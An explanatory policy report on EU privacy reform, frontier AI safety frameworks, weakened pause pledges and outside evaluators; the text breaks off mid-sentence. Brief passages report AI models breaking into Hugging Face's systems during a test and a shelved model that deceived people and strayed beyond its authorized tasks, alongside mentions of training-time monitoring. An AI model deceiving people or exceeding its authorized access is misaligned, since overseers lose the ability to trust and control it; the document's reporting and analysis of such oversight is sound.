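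The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data but make it easier to use such data to train AI, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They also want to change the rules on cookies. Their version weakens the Commission's plan to let people accept or refuse cookies once, in their browser settings, according to a legal commentary published by the transatlantic business chamber EACCNY.

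Trade union researchers, as well as privacy campaigners, have criticised the Commission's proposal. The German news site netzpolitik.org, in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), reported a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used the right to see their data to defend their rights as workers.

The Council must now agree on a final text with the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking*. In March 2026 the heads of EU governments called for a deal by the end of the year (Council of the EU progress note, 2026). The existing rules stay in force until a new law replaces them.

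Member states have so far kept the law's central definition and focused on loosening narrower rules, especially those that matter for AI training, even though the concern for competitiveness makes the proposal look like the start of a race to the bottom.

If the EU loosened the GDPR, countries that copied it would not have to do the same. Their statutes would stay as they are until their own legislatures amended them, so some could end up with stricter rules than the EU. Those rules would still qualify for an adequacy decision, which requires protection essentially equivalent to Europe's. But a lower European standard would give these countries room to relax their own laws without losing access to European data.

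Voluntary promises are less secure than laws, because a company that gave GDPR rights to customers worldwide can withdraw them by revising its policy. Airbnb did this while the European law had not changed. If Europe does make it easier to train AI on personal data, developers could use European data more freely but would still face the older rules in countries that kept them. They would then have to choose between following the stricter rule everywhere and keeping separate datasets for different countries.

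## The Seoul commitments and the spread of published safety frameworks

The number of frontier developers with a published safety framework rose from one in September 2023 to twelve by December 2025. All twelve had joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies from six countries made the same promise with the same deadline, so it is possible to check who kept it and whether their frameworks are similar.

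### From the White House pledges to Seoul

Governments first asked for less specific commitments. In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies followed in September, including Cohere of Canada and Stability AI of Britain, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. They agreed to test models by attacking them, share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated content, publish each model's abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The promises would last until regulations covered the same issues. In the July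 version, they applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company could sign without changing how it treated its existing products.

None of the eight promises required companies to publish a safety framework. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

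At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to:

1. Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them.
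3. Explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, including by protecting unreleased weights.
4. Say what it would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to tell the public how they were carrying it out. They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They could change their approach as the science developed if they published their reasons.

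The pledge standardized the type of document more than its content. Each company set its own thresholds, much as members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program set their own targets. The pledge also suggested that companies take advice on thresholds from their home governments, which could make frameworks differ more between countries.

### Who signed and who published

01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later, bringing the total to twenty companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which of them have published a framework. The count by home country as of December 2025 is below.

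| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 9 of 11 (not IBM or Inflection AI) |
| China | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | 1 of 2 (Naver) |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | 1 of 2 (G42) |
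| Canada | Cohere | 1 of 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | 0 of 1 |

IBM and Samsung are partial cases. IBM summarized its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

Two Seoul signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, had still not published a safety framework by the middle of 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The index also found no published framework at Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had not signed at Seoul. In early 2026, the largest developers were revising their existing frameworks. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May, whereas it had taken thirteen months to get from version 1.0 to version 2.0.

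### What the frameworks share and where they differ

The frameworks mostly cover the same dangers. In METR's comparison of the twelve, every company but Cohere covers biological or chemical weapons, and every company but Naver explicitly covers cyberattacks or malware. Only six companies, all American, cover AI that automates AI research. Cohere's framework deals with everyday harms, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination.

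Several companies also name the same two biological dangers. A model might help someone with basic training make a known weapon, or help experts design a new one. Anthropic and OpenAI place help with new weapons at a higher level than help with known ones. G42 and Magic cover both dangers with a single threshold, and Microsoft includes both in its "High" level and again in its "Critical" level.

The frameworks agree less on how to test and when to stop. Seven of the twelve say that the company will try to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Without that, a developer could pass a dangerous model by testing it badly. The Seoul commitments include thresholds and a willingness to halt both development and deployment, but only six frameworks contain all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had therefore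 put the central promise in writing, and METR recorded only whether each clause was present, not how strong it was. By mid-2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Meanwhile, the lists of dangers in companies' frameworks were still becoming more similar. Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons in December 2025, but its 2026 version also covers loss of human control over AI. Adding a danger to the list requires some extra testing, but a company that promises to stop could lose a product.

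In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how strong the clauses are. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, since most use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

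Nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young industry, but Stelling and colleagues also compared the companies with one another. They calculated that a company adopting the best practice of any rival on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best combination scored 75% and the median company 20%. Most companies had therefore not copied better clauses that their rivals had already published.

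### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They then searched what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that each had kept its promises. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on its own disclosures.

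The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

Some of those zeros are weak evidence of poor security, because a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret, and some signatories mostly do not develop their own models. But eleven of the twelve later frameworks contain a section on protecting weights, including those of Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, which all scored zero here. Public evidence that companies keep these written promises, however, was scarce when Wang and colleagues looked. This gap between promises and evidence is to be expected, since customers cannot see how companies protect their weights.

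The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything. A company that already ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, earned the same point as one that started a bounty because of its White House pledge.

Just after the February 2025 deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) checked whether companies had kept their Seoul commitments. Ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part, although they had had nine months and could largely choose what their frameworks said. Six companies received an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and the group found vague thresholds even in OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks. The grades are one campaign group's judgement at one moment, and some companies improved their frameworks afterwards.

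### Grades for American, Chinese and European companies

The AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey sent to each company. They sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. An A is worth 4.0 and an F can be as low as 0.

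| Company | Home country | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Published a framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | D- | No | Yes |
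| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | No | No |

(Google DeepMind works from London but belongs to Google.)

American companies take the top four places, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI is almost five times the gap between the best and worst Chinese companies. Knowing that a developer is American therefore tells one little about its safety work. Audits of clothing and other factories similarly showed far more variation within countries than between them.

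Mistral's last place is evidence against the idea that strict regulation at home makes companies careful. The European Union has the most comprehensive AI law of the three regions, yet its best-known developer scored below companies from the United States, which has no comparable federal law. The reviewers gave the Chinese companies some credit for the rules they work under, but the EU's rules did not keep Mistral from ranking last.

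Mistral's grade counts against the idea that a company's safety practices reflect the strictness of its home country, though Mistral is the only European company in the index. The grade does not refute the Brussels effect. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that sells in Europe, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and the theory predicts that they would respond to it wherever they are based. Some compliance deadlines were also still ahead when the institute collected its evidence. And the EU's code of practice asks signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a company could have one that the public has not seen.

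The grades also measure openness as much as safety. The four companies that did not answer the survey have the four lowest scores. xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, did not answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. Companies that don't answer may also be less careful, but a company that did good work in private would score badly too. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report or assess how much they spend on protecting model weights.

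Some indicators give companies credit for signing the Seoul commitments or endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could reasonably oppose such a ban and still run a careful laboratory. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, so a small difference in score, such as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba, means very little.

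### Why companies published frameworks

The invitation from governments probably explains much of the timing. Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had made the White House pledges in 2023, but published frameworks only after governments at Seoul asked for them by a set date. Meta published its framework in the days before the French summit. But the invitation cannot explain the three frameworks published before it, and companies that already planned to publish had the least reason to refuse. The governments also had no way to punish a company that missed the deadline, and eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework ten months after it.

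Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, predicts publication better than signing does. All six companies that Wang and colleagues list as members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. In December 2025, five of the six members had thresholds and both halting conditions, but only G42 did among the other fourteen. The members also had the six highest scores on the White House pledges.

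The Forum coordinates some safety work and may have influenced its members to publish frameworks. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum reported in February 2026 that they had done so, without giving details. But the same six companies were also among the first seven to sign the White House pledges, and they are among the richest and most closely watched developers. Their early pledges, their wealth or the scrutiny they face could each explain both why they joined the Forum and why they published. These explanations cannot be separated using the numbers because the groups overlap almost completely.

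The text of the frameworks shows clearer signs of peer imitation. The same pair of biological dangers appears in frameworks from San Francisco and Abu Dhabi, although that alone does not prove copying. Developers also had common help from METR, which publishes sample drafts and offers support to companies that want to write a framework. Imitation did not spread the strongest clauses. If developers had copied the best of one another's commitments, the median score in Stelling and colleagues' study would be much closer to 54% than to 18%.

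The law arrived too late to have caused the first frameworks directly. Most of the twelve had published by the time the EU's code of practice appeared in July 2025, and California passed its requirement to publish a framework that September. Companies may have hoped that a voluntary framework would make legislation look less urgent or influence its content. The White House pledges were meant to last only until regulation replaced them, which shows that everyone involved expected some regulation. Law seems to have mattered more for later frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller ones as American and European deadlines approached.

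Government invitations and the example of peers therefore seem to have been enough to get most large American developers and a few others to publish safety frameworks. They did much less to determine what the frameworks contained.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge is less demanding than the Seoul commitments. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his residence in Scotland, and the resulting ten principles were released at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that they include the statements that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. The notes under each principle are more concrete, including one that people should be able to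 appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about their health, education or treatment by the courts.

It is not clear that anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the announcement by the British foundation that ran the talks, lists no signatories. It says that people from those five companies and Amazon contributed, along with unnamed others. OpenAI's George Osborne said there that the company welcomed the principles, which commits it to very little.

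LaCasse says it is unclear whether the commitments are binding, but nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone could enforce them. The Ditchley Foundation says they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9 notes that they carry no penalties and that no organization will check whether companies follow them. They also set no deadline, unlike the accord American developers reached with the White House the same autumn.

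The Midas Project could grade the Seoul signatories because they had promised a specific document by a specific date. It would be hard to say what would break a promise to be prudent. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the seven experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

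## How leading developers rewrote their promises to pause

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all revised what their safety frameworks promised about stopping work on a dangerous model. Stopping puts a developer at a disadvantage because it delays the developer's products while rivals carry on. If competition weakens voluntary standards, promises to stop will probably be among the first that developers drop, and they will probably name their rivals as the reason.

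### Anthropic's duty to pause

In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

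Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a set of protections called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic promised that "we will pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready. If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw a released model, or delete the weights of a model that it could not protect.

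In a footnote, Anthropic had already written that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

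Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists its remaining commitments about competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one:

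- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does.
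- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar cost, it must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay.

None of these requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first, but the 2025 footnote already allowed for that. The larger change applies when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing. Version 2.2 required it to pause in that case unless it decided to make an exception, while version 3.0 requires a delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information.

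Anthropic also dropped a security requirement. Version 2.2 required protection against theft by states once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 recommends security of roughly that strength for the industry, and Anthropic itself plans to research ambitious new ways of achieving it.

In return, Anthropic committed to disclose more. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it grades itself against. An outsider must review any risk report that covers a highly capable model if the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic also promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections.

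After readers questioned the new wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix does not cover. This may be sincere, but a company can consider pausing and decide against it without breaking its word.

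### Why Anthropic changed its policy

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models were available. Second, governments had acted slowly and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

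Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's intent.

The policy also includes an argument about competition. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

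This is some of the clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety framework, because Anthropic named its rivals as a reason. But it only partly fits the pattern of a race downward, because Anthropic changed its promise without waiting for a rival to act. It wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The ambiguity of the tests would also have been a problem for a company with no rivals.

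Some earlier changes had little to do with competition. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to systems that handle the weights. It explained that the biological danger came mainly from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

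### OpenAI's competitor clause

According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 limited both the development and release of models based on their level of risk. The April 2025 version kept limits on both. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it has considerable influence over how long the halt lasts.

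The 2025 version also contains a competitor clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first:

1. Rigorously confirm that this has happened.
2. Judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. Acknowledge the change publicly.
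4. Keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasoned that a rival's careless release would raise the risk to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the new version appeared. But the clause is stricter than Anthropic's footnote, which could apply before a rival had released anything and did not require Anthropic to stay ahead of that rival.

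OpenAI also changed which dangers the framework covers. It removed persuasion, which it said it would handle through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of dangers that need more research, and made self-improving AI a separate category. OpenAI's separate framework for California and the European Union does cover harmful manipulation, which is closely related to persuasion, so legal requirements seem to have led the company to restore some of what it had removed.

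### What reviewers found

The AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's report and the main outside review of these changes, found that all four developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Some cited conditions about competitors, and the institute's expert reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

The institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing, and found it unclear who at the company could stop a release over its executives' objections. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators acted. The institute's summary does not give Meta's reasons.

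| Company | Weakened or dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Duty to pause, now dependent on what competitors do; duty to protect the most capable models from theft by states | Regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, published safety goals |
| OpenAI | Safeguards, which it may now lower if a rival is careless; persuasion as a tracked danger | AI self-improvement as a separate category; separate reports on capabilities and safeguards |
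| Google DeepMind | Pledge to pause | Manipulation, misaligned models and models used inside the company |
| Meta | Pledge to pause | Loss of human control; more detail on how it identifies dangers |

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which NPR stations carried, also covers the AI Safety Index, so it is not a second, independent finding. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Anyone can check the claims about Anthropic and OpenAI against the companies' own texts, although OpenAI's text still contained an instruction to halt. The claims about Google DeepMind and Meta depend more on the institute's judgement.

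### When a competitor clause protects a standard

A competitor clause can keep a standard in place or help to end it, as an example with two developers shows. Each must decide whether to keep a costly safeguard. If both keep it, each gains a benefit *B*, such as public trust, and pays a cost *c*. If only one keeps it, that developer pays *c* and loses business, *L*, to its rival, which gains *G*. If both drop it, each gets nothing. The example uses illustrative values of *B* = 10, *c* = 2, *L* = 4 and *G* = 5.

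| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps it** | *B* − *c* = 8 | −*c* − *L* = −6 |
| **Developer drops it** | *G* = 5 | 0 |

Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will keep the safeguard. On average, it gets *p*(*B* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)(*c* + *L*) from keeping the safeguard and *pG* from dropping it. Keeping it pays if:

*p* > (*c* + *L*) / (*B* + *L* − *G*)

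With these numbers, *p* must exceed 6/9, or about 0.67. A developer with less confidence in its rival will drop the safeguard, even though both would be better off if both kept it. If *G* rises to 9, the threshold becomes 1.2, which is higher than any probability can be, so a developer does better by dropping the safeguard however trustworthy its rival is.

Now suppose the developer promises to keep the safeguard only as long as its rival does, and can immediately see what the rival is doing. It no longer risks the loss of 6, because it would drop the safeguard too and get 0. With *G* = 5, keeping the safeguard is now the better choice at any probability above zero. A competitor clause can therefore make a company willing to promise something it would otherwise consider too risky.

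If both developers have such a clause, it also discourages cheating, even with *G* = 9. A developer that drops the safeguard gets 9 until its rival notices, after which both get 0. Over a fixed period, cheating beats a steady 8 only if it stays hidden for more than eight-ninths of it.

So the clause works best for safeguards that rivals can see, such as a released model's refusals, and does little to deter a company from neglecting the security of its weights.

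A mistake can end the standard even when neither developer intends to cheat. If one developer wrongly concludes that its rival has dropped the safeguard, it drops its own. The rival then sees a real breach and does the same, and both end up with 0. Two developers that start without the safeguard can also each wait indefinitely for the other to adopt it.

More rivals make a standard harder to keep. Suppose one careless developer is enough to cause the loss of 6, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping the safeguard. With three rivals, the chance that all of them keep it is 73%, above the 67% needed to make keeping it worthwhile. With four, the chance falls to 66%, which is too low.

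One weakness of Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is that it applies only if *all* of the relevant competitors are careful. A single careless or secretive developer, in the United States or China, could release Anthropic from the duty. If every developer adopted the same commitment, none would have to act first.

OpenAI's conditions address some of these problems. OpenAI must confirm a rival's conduct, which makes false alarms less likely, and must stay more protective than the rival, which limits how far it can lower its safeguards. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own almost as far. The condition about overall risk may not help much either, since each company can truthfully say that it adds little to a danger others have created, even if together they add a great deal.

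Real developers might find a standard easier to keep than the two in the example would. An accident could cost a careless company far more than it gained by being careless. Cautious customers might also prefer the safer supplier, in which case a company could keep the safeguard without losing business, even if others didn't keep it.

### Delayed models and outside evaluators

Companies sometimes acted more cautiously in 2026 than they would in a simple race to lower safety standards. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also expanded its automatic monitoring of models in training, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI continued some work on Astra, the model it suspected had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks,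 but only under stricter security.

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and prepared to release the model. This fits the wording of its framework, but it is much weaker than many readers might expect from the word "halt". Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. That would add a check during training, whether or not the developer planned to release the model.

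OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

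OpenAI made a real sacrifice by giving up a planned release, though perhaps a fairly small one, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

Leading developers also supported giving outsiders more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). OpenAI backed a bill in Congress that would require frontier developers to have such evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, proposed that American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release.

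Two companies soon acted without waiting for a law. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gave six METR employees this kind of access in October. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

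Outside reviewers have criticized the companies that gave them access. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the company's models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called the company's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, a harsher judgment than factories usually had to publish when they paid for their own audits.

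Access alone does not give evaluators power over a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement to fix what they find. The safety inspector under the Bangladesh Accord had more power, since brands had to drop factories that refused to make repairs. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that sceptics also question the independence of the evaluator METR because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

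Companies became freer to continue with a dangerous model around the time they became more cautious in some of their decisions. The Hugging Face incident and the growing abilities of their models probably explain much of the caution. But managers can abandon this restraint if they change their minds, and a firmer promise would have made that harder.

### Proposals for joint limits

Developers that don't want to stop alone could stop together. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they would support the option of slowing or pausing. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that these offers depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

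Support grew in September, when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed a potential pause after a series of hacking incidents. Olson reports that share prices dipped and critics quickly objected. The White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could protect their lead. This is a serious concern, because an agreement that makes rivals safer can also make it harder for new ones to catch up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining collective action among developers with government measures, which might ease this concern if officials had a say in the terms.

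OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November. They suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit, and the limits would change over time.

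Such a limit needs a measure that every developer can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with a lower figure meaning better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that developers can calculate for very different models.

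Anthropic replied four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it much better at predicting text. A developer could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. In the two-developer example, a measure that is easy to game gives each developer less reason to trust that the other is keeping the agreement.

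Publishing these figures is a small step toward a joint standard, since each company can now partly see how the other's models compare. But neither has accepted a limit, and they do not yet agree on what to measure.

A joint limit could also break competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

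The lawsuit's claims are unproven, but they show why a company might prefer a competitor clause to an agreement. Each company writes its own clause, so it can say that it decided alone. It may still face legal risk if courts treat public statements as evidence of a deal. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Guidance could make it safer to share test results or compare safeguards, but an agreement to delay products would remain harder to defend because it restricts what customers can buy.

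## The European Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it says little about how. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and its safety rules resemble the frameworks developers had already published. A company that signs can use its framework as evidence that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that violate the Act.

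### Which models the Code covers

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies can build products on it. The EU sorts these models mainly by how many calculations it took to train them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, explains that basic duties begin at 10²³ calculations. The developer must then document the model and have a copyright policy. At 10²⁵, a hundred times as many, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft and attack. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can impose these additional duties on a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

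As of May 2026, estimates by the research group Epoch AI put about eighteen models above the higher threshold. The true number was probably larger, because many developers no longer say how much computing power they use.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models of all sizes. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with the heavier duties, so a company can sign the whole Code without having to write a safety framework.

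### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

For each model it covers, a signatory must:

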